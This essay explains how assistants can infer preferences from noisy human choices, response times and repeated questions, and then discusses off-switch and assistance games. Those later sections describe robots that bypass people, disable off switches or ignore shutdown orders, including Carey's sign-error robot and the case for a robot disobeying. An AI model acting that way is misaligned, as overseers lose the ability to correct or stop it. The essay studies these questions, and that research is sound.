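Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny error in the discount rate can ruin inferences about short-sighted people, while Hong and colleagues found only gradual harm. The results differ mainly because the observer in Hong and colleagues' experiments had only one number to infer, such as the value of reaching a goal or the position of a landing pad, which left no room for huge rewards that cancel. Skalse and Abate allow any reward at all, and they note that restricting the possibilities might avoid some of their negative results. An assistant that assumes a customer cares only about taste, price and salt is much safer from such errors than one that considers every possible motive, as long as that assumption is right.

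The effect of a wrong β depends on how much data there is. If the observer sees unlimited choices from a Boltzmann-rational person, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, so Skalse and Abate count it as harmless. But when the observer has only five choices to learn from, β determines how far one slip can outweigh everything else the observer knows.

The results of the simulations by Chan and colleagues look much worse than those of Ghosal and colleagues, partly because the observer in Chan's simulations used a high, fixed β. Most of Chan's simulated people also had no random noise, so they made the same error every time they faced the same situation. An observer that treats those repetitions as independent choices becomes very sure of the wrong reward.

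A fitted β is therefore a tolerable approximation if the person still chooses the best option more often than any other, and if roughly the same β fits different questions. Even then, it is most reliable for identifying the best option, less reliable for ranking the others, and least reliable for estimating how much they differ in value. If the person usually chooses a worse option because of a habit, a misjudged risk or a neglected future consequence, no positive β fits their choices.

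Habits are less of a problem when the observer can study many people with the same goal. Suppose 100 players all score 1 more with soup than with salad, and each has settled on a habit according to the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. About 73 always make soup and 27 always make salad. An observer who sees one choice from each player will correctly conclude that soup scores more, but an observer who sees 100 choices from one of the 27 will confidently conclude the opposite. Combining players' choices works in Overcooked because the game gives everyone the same goal. Canteen customers may want different things, so other people's lunches can't show whether someone who always eats salad likes it best or has just got used to it.

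## Observations that tell the causes apart

Another thousand lunches would show more exactly how often the customer chooses soup, but not why. Each of the ten explanations for the original record can produce a soup share of exactly 0.7, so an assistant needs another kind of data to choose between them. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that the frequencies of choices between two options reveal no preference at all unless the observer assumes something about the noise. For example, the customer may usually prefer soup slightly, but sometimes prefer salad by so much that salad is better on average.

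A canteen app can easily collect other evidence by timing each order, repeating a question, changing the menu, or letting customers say they don't mind. Of these, response times have the most developed theory.

### How long a choice takes

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, treats a choice as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. A running total starts at zero and drifts towards soup at an average rate v, which represents how much better soup is for the customer. Random noise pushes the total up and down along the way. The customer orders soup if the total reaches an upper boundary b first, and salad if it reaches −b first. With one standard unit of noise, the chance of soup and the average time are

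$$P(\text{soup}) = \sigma(2bv) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

and the average time is b² if v = 0. The first formula is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2b. A customer with distant boundaries waits for more evidence before ordering and makes fewer mistakes.

Slow answers suggest near-ties because a total with little drift wanders for longer before it reaches either boundary. For b = 1, the model predicts:

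| Advantage of the better dish (v) | Share choosing it | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.42 | 70% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

Decision times are most useful when a customer almost always makes the same choice, which is when frequencies are least useful. Between the last two rows, the share hardly changes, but the average time falls by 40%. Near a tie, frequencies are more useful than times. A customer who takes soup 70% of the time decides only 6% faster on average than one who is indifferent, and individual times vary so much that detecting this difference would take well over a thousand lunches.

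For the original record, timing is a better guide to how careful the customer is. The sloppy customer who prefers soup by 0.85 (b = 0.5) and the careful one who prefers it by 0.085 (b = 5) have the same record of choices, but the careful one takes a hundred times as long to choose, on average. Timing can therefore separate β from the difference in value. It doesn't give us a common unit for comparing people, because doubling someone's drift, boundary and noise together changes neither their choices nor their times.

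In this basic version, a person's soup orders and salad orders take equally long on average. In practice, though, mistakes are often slower than correct answers. One variant of the model accounts for this by moving the boundaries closer together as time passes, so people settle for weaker evidence in slow decisions.

### Preferences without a noise formula

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer wanted to learn preferences from response times without assuming drift-diffusion or any other particular form of noise. In their framework, the difference in utility between soup and salad varies from day to day. They assume only that its average is the true difference and that the customer decides faster when that day's difference is larger, whichever dish it favours.

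Let p be the probability of soup, and let F_soup(t) and F_salad(t) be the shares of soup orders and salad orders that the customer completes within time t. Their theorem says that soup is at least as good as salad if

$$F_{\text{salad}}(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\, F_{\text{soup}}(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

and strictly better if the inequality is also strict at some t. For seven soups in ten, the multiplier is 7/3. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler version: whatever time limit we set, the customer must have chosen soup within it at least as often as salad.

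The proof is short. A fast choice means a large difference that day, so if soup leads at every time limit, differences of any given size or more favour soup at least as often as salad. The average difference v̄ is

$$\bar v = \int_0^\infty \left[\,P(\text{soup ahead by more than } w) - P(\text{salad ahead by more than } w)\,\right] dw$$

and no part of this integral can be negative.

Suppose all three salad orders took two seconds and the seven soup orders took between five and nine. Salad leads 3–0 at three seconds, so the condition fails. This doesn't reveal a preference for salad, because salad would have to lead at every time limit, and soup is ahead by the end. The test can only confirm the majority choice or leave the question open. An assistant should still be cautious when the result is open, because someone who usually prefers soup slightly and sometimes prefers salad a lot would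 be likely to produce one.

If the noise is symmetric around the true difference, as in the Boltzmann rule, the condition always identifies the right dish given enough data. *Time Will Tell* (2018) also proves that unrelated noise in the times, such as random interruptions, doesn't change this, as long as differences of every size can occur.

### Predicting choices nobody has seen

With symmetric noise, response times can also rank two dishes that the customer has never compared. As Alós-Ferrer explained to EU Research, someone who prefers both Hersheys and Mars to M&Ms could like either Hersheys or Mars more. But if they choose Mars over M&Ms quickly and Hersheys over M&Ms slowly, Mars is probably their favourite.

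The right measure of speed is the time by which the customer has chosen the dish on half of all occasions, counting those when they chose the other dish in the total, rather than the average time. If the customer chose soup at seven of ten lunches, this is the time of the fifth-fastest soup choice. Under symmetric noise, the day's difference exceeds its average half the time, so this is how long the customer takes when the difference is exactly average.

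Suppose soup reaches the halfway mark against salad at four seconds, and stew reaches it against salad at six. The customer then prefers soup to stew. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, we can predict how often they will choose soup over stew. The prediction is the share of all soup-or-salad occasions on which they chose soup within six seconds, the time stew took to reach the halfway mark. If they did so on 65% of those occasions, we predict 65%.

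*Time Will Tell* (2021), the published version of the paper, tested the method on choices between snacks. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* that 81% of its predictions for new pairs were correct. They tested the method themselves on two existing data sets of choices between gambles. It predicted 76% of new choices correctly in one and 72% in the other, while no standard method for estimating attitudes to risk exceeded 60% in the first or 59% in the second.

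Some of these correct predictions may have had little to do with timing. If a customer prefers soup to salad and salad to a sandwich, we can predict that they prefer soup to the sandwich without timing their choices. The advantage over standard methods also disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani added the assumption of identical noise and predicted exact frequencies. The evidence therefore supports using the method to rank options more than to measure the distance between them. The method also needs people to repeat the same choices, which chatbot raters rarely do.

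Response times can also help show whether circular choices, such as soup over salad, salad over a sandwich, and the sandwich over soup, are mistakes or real preferences. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) combined response times and choice frequencies from two data sets and found that a substantial proportion of such circles reflected real preferences, which no single ranking with added noise could explain. An assistant that treats every circle as carelessness will therefore sometimes correct choices that the customer meant to make.

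### Timing the people who train AI models

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply drift-diffusion to reward learning. If Y is 1 when a rater picks the first answer and −1 when they pick the second, the two formulas above combine into

$$\frac{v}{b} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

The difference in reward, measured relative to the boundary, is the average choice divided by the average time. With only one judgment per question, a developer has to predict the average time from similar questions, and errors in that prediction would carry over to the reward. Sawarni and colleagues design a training objective in which small prediction errors nearly cancel out.

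They prove that, for simple reward models, the statistical error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when a method uses choices alone, but only linearly with their method, which also uses response times. In one simulation with 2,000 comparisons, adding response times cut the squared error in the estimated reward by 29% with the closest decision boundary and by 50% with the most distant. The loss from picking worse options fell by only 15% and 18%, presumably because many errors in estimated preference strength don't change which option ranks first. All the response times, even in a test with real images, came from the drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, and everyone shared one reward function. The results therefore show that the method works if the model is right, but they don't test whether real raters behave like the model.

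Echenique and colleagues don't assume that all raters share the same reward. They let every rater have a different drift, ask each for a single anonymous answer, and estimate the average drift. In the earlier curry example, the fans of the mild curry lost the vote although they cared much more. Votes don't record that difference, but response times would reflect it. With β = 1, so that b = 0.5, the fans of the mild curry would take a third as long to answer, on average, as the others.

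The method gives each answer a weight that depends on how long it took, positive for the hot curry and negative for the mild one. An answer after 0.05 units of time counts for 8, and one after 0.15 units for about 1.4. Echenique and colleagues prove that these weights average to exactly each rater's true drift, so the overall average is also correct. In the model, this removes a distortion that is unavoidable with votes alone.

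The method estimates b from the fastest answers, since even someone with a strong preference needs time to reach a distant boundary. This seems risky when people don't behave as the model assumes. We'd expect accidental taps and clicks made without reading to be among the fastest answers too, and the method would give them a lot of weight.

Their test on real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The researchers scored each estimate by how closely its direction matched the average of the participants' individual estimates, where 1 is a perfect match. With 5,000 anonymous answers, their method scored about 0.998, slightly better than the 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The target was an average of Bradley–Terry estimates, which give more weight to people who choose more consistently, so it wasn't a clean measure of average utility.

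The method works only if all raters have the same boundary. If someone's boundary is twice as far away as the developer assumes, the ratio formula makes them seem to care half as much as they do, while using only their choices makes them seem to care twice as much. Repeated answers from each person would let the developer estimate both boundary and drift, but the method was attractive because it didn't need them.

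Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption. They compare times only within a group, such as one rater's answers, so that a slow reader's times are not compared with a fast reader's. Within each group, they train the reward model to give larger differences to the faster answers. In simulations, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

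The training method failed when Kaufmann and colleagues used response times from MultiPref, a data set in which 227 people compared chatbot answers. The times weren't a useful signal of how strongly raters preferred an answer. The raters had also graded several qualities and written justifications, and the time this took may have obscured how long they spent choosing. When the researchers instead ranked comparisons by how many of four raters agreed, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points, so the method can work with a good signal of preference strength.

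### Why people are slow

A person may be slow to choose because they are reading the options. Reading takes a second or two in the canteen, but it can take minutes with two chatbot answers, and longer answers take longer to read regardless of which is better. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate and subtract a reading time that is the same for everyone. They leave varying reading times to future work, but suggest that a model could include answer length as a separate influence. Sawarni and colleagues prove that their method tolerates small errors in the assumed reading time, which is less reassuring when the error may be larger than the decision time itself.

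Distraction does little harm if it affects soup and salad orders equally. Delays that depend on the choice are more dangerous. If salad is at the bottom of the screen and takes two more seconds to reach, every salad order looks hesitant. Soup may then lead at every time limit only because of the layout, and the test will appear to confirm a preference for soup that the choices don't establish.

Raters may also be slow because they are careful, tired or working in a second language. Comparing each rater only with themselves controls for steady differences between people, but not for a rater who slows down during the afternoon.

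Even a perfectly measured decision time reflects both how much a difference matters and how easy it is to see. A rater can reject a spelling mistake in a second but need a minute to find a dangerous error in medical advice. Habit also confuses the measure, because someone who has ordered soup for years may choose it instantly without liking it much. Response times therefore seem most useful for comparing similar questions that the same person answers on the same screen.

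### Asking again

If the app repeats the question seconds after the customer orders salad, a customer who ordered it by mistake will switch to soup, and one who wants salad today will order it again. If each answer were an independent draw with a 30% chance of salad, the customer would confirm all three salad orders only 2.7% of the time. Three confirmations would therefore be decent evidence against both mistakes and independent draws.

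The weakness of repeating a question is that people remember what they just said and may want to look consistent. Asking a few other questions in between helps a little. Waiting until another day removes most of the memory but gives tastes time to change, so repeating the question both within the hour and on another day is more informative than doing either alone. Answers that match within the hour but differ across days suggest changing tastes, while answers that differ even within the hour suggest noise, indecision or a wish to mix.

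Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should make checks like these before they combine people's answers. Some answers are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, given only because someone asked and not because the person holds an opinion. In two data sets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions rather than being random. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

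These effects are large, so it matters whom developers leave out. But they don't show that the remaining majority's choices are closer to what people want. A rater can contradict themselves because the question is hard and they care about both sides. A filter that removes such raters along with the careless ones will favour people who find the question simple.

### Changing what people see

Shuffling the order of the dishes reveals how often people tap without reading. The customer who taps the top item without reading on a fifth of days takes soup 56% of the time when salad is listed first, and would take it 76% of the time if soup came first. The gap of 20 percentage points equals the share of taps made without reading, so the app can measure that share without asking the customer anything.

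Adding or removing a dish tests other explanations. If the smaller salad acts as a decoy, changing tastes can't fully explain the choices, but hard comparisons or limited attention could. Removing soup shows what the customer likes next best, but not why they sometimes chose salad when soup was available. A large discount on salad can help distinguish a near-tie from indecision, as in the small-improvement test.

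To find out whether the customer overlooked something, the app can show every dish with a clear description and make the customer look at each one before ordering. A salad lover who had noticed the side cabinet on only three days in ten should then order salad every time. Five salads in a row would be enough to take this explanation seriously, since at the old rate that would happen about once in 400 tries. If the customer instead prefers soup and had missed it on three days in ten, the test would take longer, because at the old rate five soups in a row would happen 17% of the time and ten in a row 3% of the time.

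A full list can also make the choice harder, because someone who reads twenty descriptions may get tired and choose worse. The app should therefore make the same dishes easier to see without adding new ones.

### Letting people decline, and asking how sure they are

Adding two buttons to the app, "either is fine" and "I can't say", would distinguish customers who don't mind from those who can't decide. The app has to act on the answer, because people in a hurry will press a button that merely skips the question. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, where answering "don't know" affected what participants later received, people gave that answer rarely but sensibly.

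Developers who offer such buttons need a way to use the answers. Kaufmann and colleagues discard ties, but point out that a tie is evidence of a small difference. "I can't say" may instead mean that each option is much better than the other in some way, and treating it as a tie would lose that information.

A customer's report of low confidence suggests that they found the comparison close or difficult. High confidence on both soup days and salad days suggests that they knew what they wanted each time and that it changed. But confidence reports don't help detect a misread menu or an overlooked dish, because people are also confident when they make those errors.

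Apps should also avoid confusing how sure people are with how much they care. MultiPref's raters marked each preference as slight or clear, which is closer to a measure of how much they cared. Using those marks improved accuracy on the separate benchmark by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Kaufmann and colleagues think the gain was small because self-reports are noisy and too few comparisons had different marks. A two-level scale also records little detail, and Whitfill and Slocum had better results when they asked for amounts of money.

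### The tests applied to seven soups and three salads

The table shows what each explanation for the ten lunches predicts if the app runs these tests on the same customer. The predictions are tendencies, and one customer may have several reasons for ordering salad.

| Why the record is mixed | Time taken | Asked again at once after a salad | Smaller salad added | All dishes clearly shown | "Either" or "can't say" | Confidence |
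|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup slightly better, noisy comparison | Slow | Often soup | Ordinary salad doesn't gain | Still mixed | Sometimes "either" | Low |
| Exact tie | Slow, unless the customer has stopped comparing | Either dish | Ordinary salad may gain | Still mixed | "Either" | Low |
| Taste changes from day to day | Quick on most days | Salad | Ordinary salad doesn't gain | Still mixed | Neither | High |
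| Can't rank the dishes | Slow | Either dish | Ordinary salad may gain | Still mixed | "Can't say" | Low |
| Trying things out | Slow at first, then faster | Salad | Customer may try the small one too | Still mixed at first | "Can't say" at first | Rises with experience |
| Misjudged what was in a dish | Slow or quick | Salad | Ordinary salad may gain | Mostly one dish | Neither | Often high |
| Pressed the wrong button | Often quick | Soup | A few accidental orders | Still a few slips | Neither | High, but about soup |
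| Overlooked a dish | Quick | Salad | Ordinary salad may gain | One dish every time | Neither | High |
| Two people share the account | Quick | Salad | Ordinary salad doesn't gain | Still mixed | Neither | High |
| Wants variety | Quick if planned | Salad | Ordinary salad doesn't gain | Still mixed | Neither, or asks for a mixture | High |

Suppose the customer ordered all three salads quickly and confidently, confirmed each one when the app asked again, and kept ordering both dishes after seeing the full list. The most likely explanations are then changing tastes, a shared account and a wish for variety, which have almost identical rows in the table. The app can check for a shared account by asking who is eating. To separate the other two, it can invite the customer to order all five of next week's lunches on Monday morning. Someone who wants variety can choose a mixture straight away, but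 someone who wants soup only when it's cold will need to know the weather first.

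## What the assistant should do when the cause is uncertain

An assistant has to order lunch before it can finish its tests, so several explanations for the seven soups and three salads will still be possible. Help that suits one explanation can do harm if another is true.

| Likely cause | Helpful action | Cost if the cause is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Likes both dishes equally | Order whichever is cheaper or quicker | Someone who cared loses the choice |
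| Can't rank them | Explain the trade-off and let the customer choose | Someone who doesn't mind reads it for nothing |
| Finds the menu confusing | Describe the dishes more simply | The short version may omit what an undecided person needs |
| Presses the wrong button | Ask for confirmation | Everyone else makes an extra tap |
| Overlooked the salad | Point it out | Someone who had already rejected it may feel pushed |
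| Still trying things out | Leave some days open | Someone who knows their favourite gets a few worse lunches |

The first action is the riskiest because it takes the decision away from the customer. Suppose salad is 50p cheaper, and the assistant is 80% sure that the customer likes the two dishes equally. If they don't, soup is worth £3 more to them today. Compared with ordering soup, ordering salad gains 50p four times out of five and loses £2.50 the fifth time, for an average loss of 10p. If the assistant asks first and the customer answers correctly, the average gain is 40p, before subtracting anything for the time and annoyance of being asked.

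### When to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this decision in its simplest form. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both get a payoff of U if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't, but only the person knows U. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the person, including disabling the off switch.

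A person who never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting can't do worse than the robot's other options. Waiting is strictly better if, given what the robot knows, U could be positive or negative. A robot that pursues what the person wants therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

Suppose the assistant is considering a standing order that is worth +2 to the customer with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Real people make mistakes, so suppose also that the customer is Boltzmann with β = 0.5 and answers correctly 73% of the time. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 2 × 0.73 − 0.4 × 2 × 0.27 = 0.66.

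| What the assistant does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Places the order without asking | 0.40 |
| Asks a customer who never errs | 1.20 |
| Asks a customer with β = 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Asks a customer with β = 0.1 | 0.30 |

An assistant that puts β at 0.1 will therefore stop asking. In general, asking is worth 2p − 0.8 here, where p is the chance of a correct answer. This beats acting alone when p is above 0.6, or β above about 0.2. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number, so a high β in their paper means a noisy person.)

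Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating β was the safer mistake in reward inference, but in this example it leads to the larger loss. An assistant that assumes β is 0.1 when it is actually 0.5 acts alone and loses 0.26, while one that assumes 0.5 when it is actually 0.1 asks and loses only 0.10. An assistant could use a low β to learn from lunch orders and a higher one to decide whether to listen, since a customer probably answers a direct question more carefully than they place a routine order.

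When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting beats the robot's best other option by

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{the person overrules the robot})$$

where π is the probability that the person allows the action. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's answer depends strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if lightning, rather than a person, pressed the switch.

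If the robot is certain about U, the first term disappears and any human error makes waiting a bad idea. That can be right, as in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong won't wait either. Making the robot artificially unsure also leads to losses, because it then asks, or does nothing, when it should act. In their simulations, this loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

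The robot also has less reason to defer if it can learn the answer elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of another source as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are informative.

### Sound instructions that look like noise

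The assistant usually estimates β from past choices, so a wrong explanation of those choices can make it ignore a good instruction. Suppose the salad lover notices the side cabinet on three days in ten, and their ratings after eating show that salad is better by 2. An assistant that assumes they always saw both dishes will find that they chose the worse one seven times out of ten.

Now the assistant considers a standing order for curry, with the same odds and payoffs as before. If it expects the customer to be right only 30% of the time, asking is worth −0.2, so it orders the curry without asking. If the customer then objects, the assistant's confidence that curry is good rises from 60% to 78%, because it expects the customer to usually be wrong. But this time the customer can see the whole question and may answer it perfectly.

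An assistant can also mistake a considered change of mind for a slip. Suppose an assistant with β = 1 starts with even odds on whether a customer values soup 1 unit more or 1 unit less than salad, and assumes that this preference never changes. After the customer orders soup 20 times in a row, the odds that they prefer soup are about 485 million to 1. Their doctor then tells them to eat less salt, and they cancel the soup. The odds fall only to about 178 million to 1, so the assistant treats the cancellation as a slip. It would take 21 cancellations in a row, including this one, for the assistant to conclude that the customer more likely prefers salad.

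If the assistant instead allows a 1% chance each day that the preference reverses, it changes its conclusion on the fourth cancellation. If it also gives cancellations a β of 5, because people rarely cancel an order without thinking, the first cancellation is enough to make the odds 2.4 to 1 that the customer now prefers salad. With the higher β alone, the odds after one cancellation would still be over 3 million to 1 for soup.

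*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together guarantee that an assistant of this kind will respect the off switch. One is that the person never requests a shutdown when it isn't needed, which rules out slips. Another is that the assistant knows what the person has observed, but that condition fails in the example of the salad in the side cabinet.

The assistant may also know something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting some files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits:

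| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user does best by saying yes only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the other kind, the average is 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

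Giving the user more information doesn't always help. Garber and colleagues show that it can make the best assistant defer less. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to a rational user without losing anything. In the canteen, the assistant should show the customer the salad before asking about soup, rather than ask a vague question and then guess how much the customer noticed.

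### When obedience costs value

After asking, an assistant must still decide whether to do what the customer says. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants. If the person sometimes errs and the second robot's model is right, that robot does better because it can average out mistakes that the first robot would act on.

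Suppose a customer with β = 1 always values soup over salad by 1. They order soup 73% of the time, so an obedient assistant loses an average of 0.27 a day, while one that has learned the preference and always brings soup loses nothing. If the customer's taste changes instead, and each salad order reflects a real wish worth 1 that day, the losses are reversed. Both explanations fit the same orders, but each favors a different policy, and the wrong policy loses 0.27 a day in either case.

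Milli and colleagues also find that a wrong β doesn't change the behavior of a robot that ignores any prior belief and acts on the reward that best fits the orders. But a wrong β can mislead the robot that would be best under a correct model. This gives developers a reason to prefer the first method, even though it is slightly worse in theory.

Leaving out a feature the person cares about is a more serious mistake than including an irrelevant one. In simulations, a robot that didn't consider all the relevant features of the options disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot that considered irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still did better than one that simply followed orders. A developer who is unsure whether the person cares about salt should therefore let the assistant consider it along with taste and price.

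"Should Robots Be Obedient?" suggests a way to detect features missing from a robot's model of a person's preferences. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the paper's simulation, and checks whether its model can explain each order. For example, an assistant might know only about taste and price when a customer orders a dish that is both blander and more expensive than another. No weighting of taste and price explains this unless the customer dislikes good food or low prices. If such orders are common, the assistant should conclude that its model is missing something and keep obeying. This test makes good use of orders that look irrational, but it can't reveal a concern that first matters after the trial.

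Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an off switch shouldn't depend on the robot's model, since people need it most when the model is wrong. In one of his games, the robot has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes a loss of 50 look like a gain. In half of those cases, it ignores the shutdown order and causes the loss. As a result, no human strategy achieves a positive average payoff. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can get an average of 0.9, but this advantage disappears if the robot can avoid situations where it would receive the order.

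A canteen can apply this without making its assistant obey every request. The assistant should always stop an order when the customer says "stop", because a missed lunch is usually a small loss. If a customer makes an unusual request for something new, such as satay when they have a peanut allergy, the assistant should check with them before ordering.

### People who can't rank the options

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who has no single ranking for the robot to learn. In their version of the game, the person first sends the robot a set of choices. The robot estimates the person's utilities from these choices, then acts, does nothing or defers to the person.

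With a single utility function, they reach much the same conclusions as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utilities never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they only approximated it.

They then give the person two utility functions, such as comfort and health, and force a choice. The person settles it with a weighted average, but the weight varies a little each time. Suppose the weight on comfort averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1:

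| Comparison | Comfort | Health | Average advantage | How often the person picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup over salad | +4 | −3 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Fresh soup over reheated soup | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | Almost always |

The average advantage is the same, but the person seems noisy only where comfort and health conflict. A robot that attributes this noise to error, and is certain of its own estimate, will never defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that data sets should let people say they can't compare two options. If the person makes no errors and can report when they can't compare options, deferring is never clearly worse than the robot's other choices.

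This is a convincing argument for recording "I can't say", but it supports less strongly the claim that forced choices make assistants uncontrollable. The robot that always bypasses the person has no uncertainty, and a robot that tracks its uncertainty may still defer after learning from forced choices. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. When soup is more comforting and salad is healthier, the theory doesn't rank the robot's actions, and the robot does nothing. The customer still needs lunch, so the assistant has to explain the trade-off or use a default the customer chose earlier.

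Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown orders strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh obeying them. They assume that people understand these orders well enough to give them without error. That seems reasonable for most adults, but not for the toddler in the car.

### What recent results assume about people

Several recent papers make assistance games look more practical, but they assume people who are easier to help than the canteen's customers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, a human and an assistant can learn to earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They assume that the human knows their own preference in every round and follows a prescribed learning algorithm, and that the assistant sees the reward afterwards. They also assume that preferences don't change in response to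 what the assistant does. These assumptions exclude customers who can't rank the dishes and those who learn to like salad because the assistant keeps ordering it.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person who chooses actions partly to teach a robot. The person and the robot use blocks to build one of two shapes. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for the first shape, while a block at the side or on top suits the second. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure they want the second. A block at the side raises the robot's belief in the first shape only from 20% to 33%, even if it assumes the person never errs. The robot then builds the second shape, and no action by the person can stop it.

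When a person puts a block at the side, a robot that expects to be taught immediately becomes certain that they want the first shape, because it reasons that someone who wanted the second would have put the block on top to avoid confusion. This certainty is dangerous if the person put the block at the side by mistake. The proof assumes a Boltzmann-rational person in the limit where errors vanish. The analysis leaves out unexpected actions, on the grounds that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and do nothing.

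The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built in 2025 shows that an assistant can use corrections with less exact reasoning. In one case, it built the walls of a house too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant treated this as information about the whole wall instead of a stray click, inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. But how it interprets a correction still depends on the simulated builder it trained with.

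### Keeping several models of the person

The assistant can keep several models of how a person chooses and take actions that do tolerably well under all of them. A canteen assistant, for example, might keep one model in which choices are noisy, one in which tastes change and one in which diners overlook dishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest research on robots whose policies suit a class of human behaviour.

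It matters what "cautious" means. Suppose the assistant in the standing-order example doesn't know whether β is 0.5 or 0.1:

- If it averages over the models, it asks whenever it gives β = 0.5 a probability above 28%.
- If it picks the action whose worst average is best, it acts alone, since that guarantees 0.40 while asking might be worth only 0.30.
- If it minimises the most it could lose by using the wrong model, it asks, because asking loses at most 0.10 and acting alone could lose 0.26.

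The third rule seems better here than the second. The second sounds the most careful, but it leads the assistant to bypass the customer, because the worst case is a customer who can't answer properly. An assistant that is already confident would reach a different answer, so it should also consider models in which its confidence is misplaced.

The basic game doesn't account for the time that questions take. Garber and colleagues cite Freedman and Gleave's 2022 finding that the off-switch game's main results require human feedback to carry no penalty. If each question lowers the payoff by 0.1 in the standing-order example, an assistant following the first rule asks only when the probability of β = 0.5 is above 55%. Under the third rule, it stops asking once the penalty per question exceeds about 0.08. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise messages,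 but an interruption takes time whether or not the robot counts it.

Waiting until the right model is clear can also take too long. A customer with β = 0.5 answers the standing-order question correctly 73% of the time, compared with 55% for β = 0.1. Even if the assistant could check every answer, it would need about 33 questions on average to reach odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the right β, which would take more than six working weeks at one question per lunch.

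The assistant can avoid most of these questions by asking only when its models lead to different actions and the difference matters more than the interruption. If soup is the best choice for tomorrow under every model, the assistant doesn't need to know which model is right. When the difference is small, it can order soup, send a message that also mentions the salad, and make cancelling easy until the kitchen starts cooking. This doesn't delay the order and interrupts the customer less than a question would, but it protects only customers who read the message.

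Adding models has diminishing returns, because with enough of them at least one will always give the assistant a reason to ask, and it will ask about everything. Customers who get a question every day may start tapping "yes" without reading. If that lowered β from 0.5 to below 0.2, the standing-order question would no longer be worth asking. An assistant should therefore save its questions for orders where a mistake would have serious consequences.
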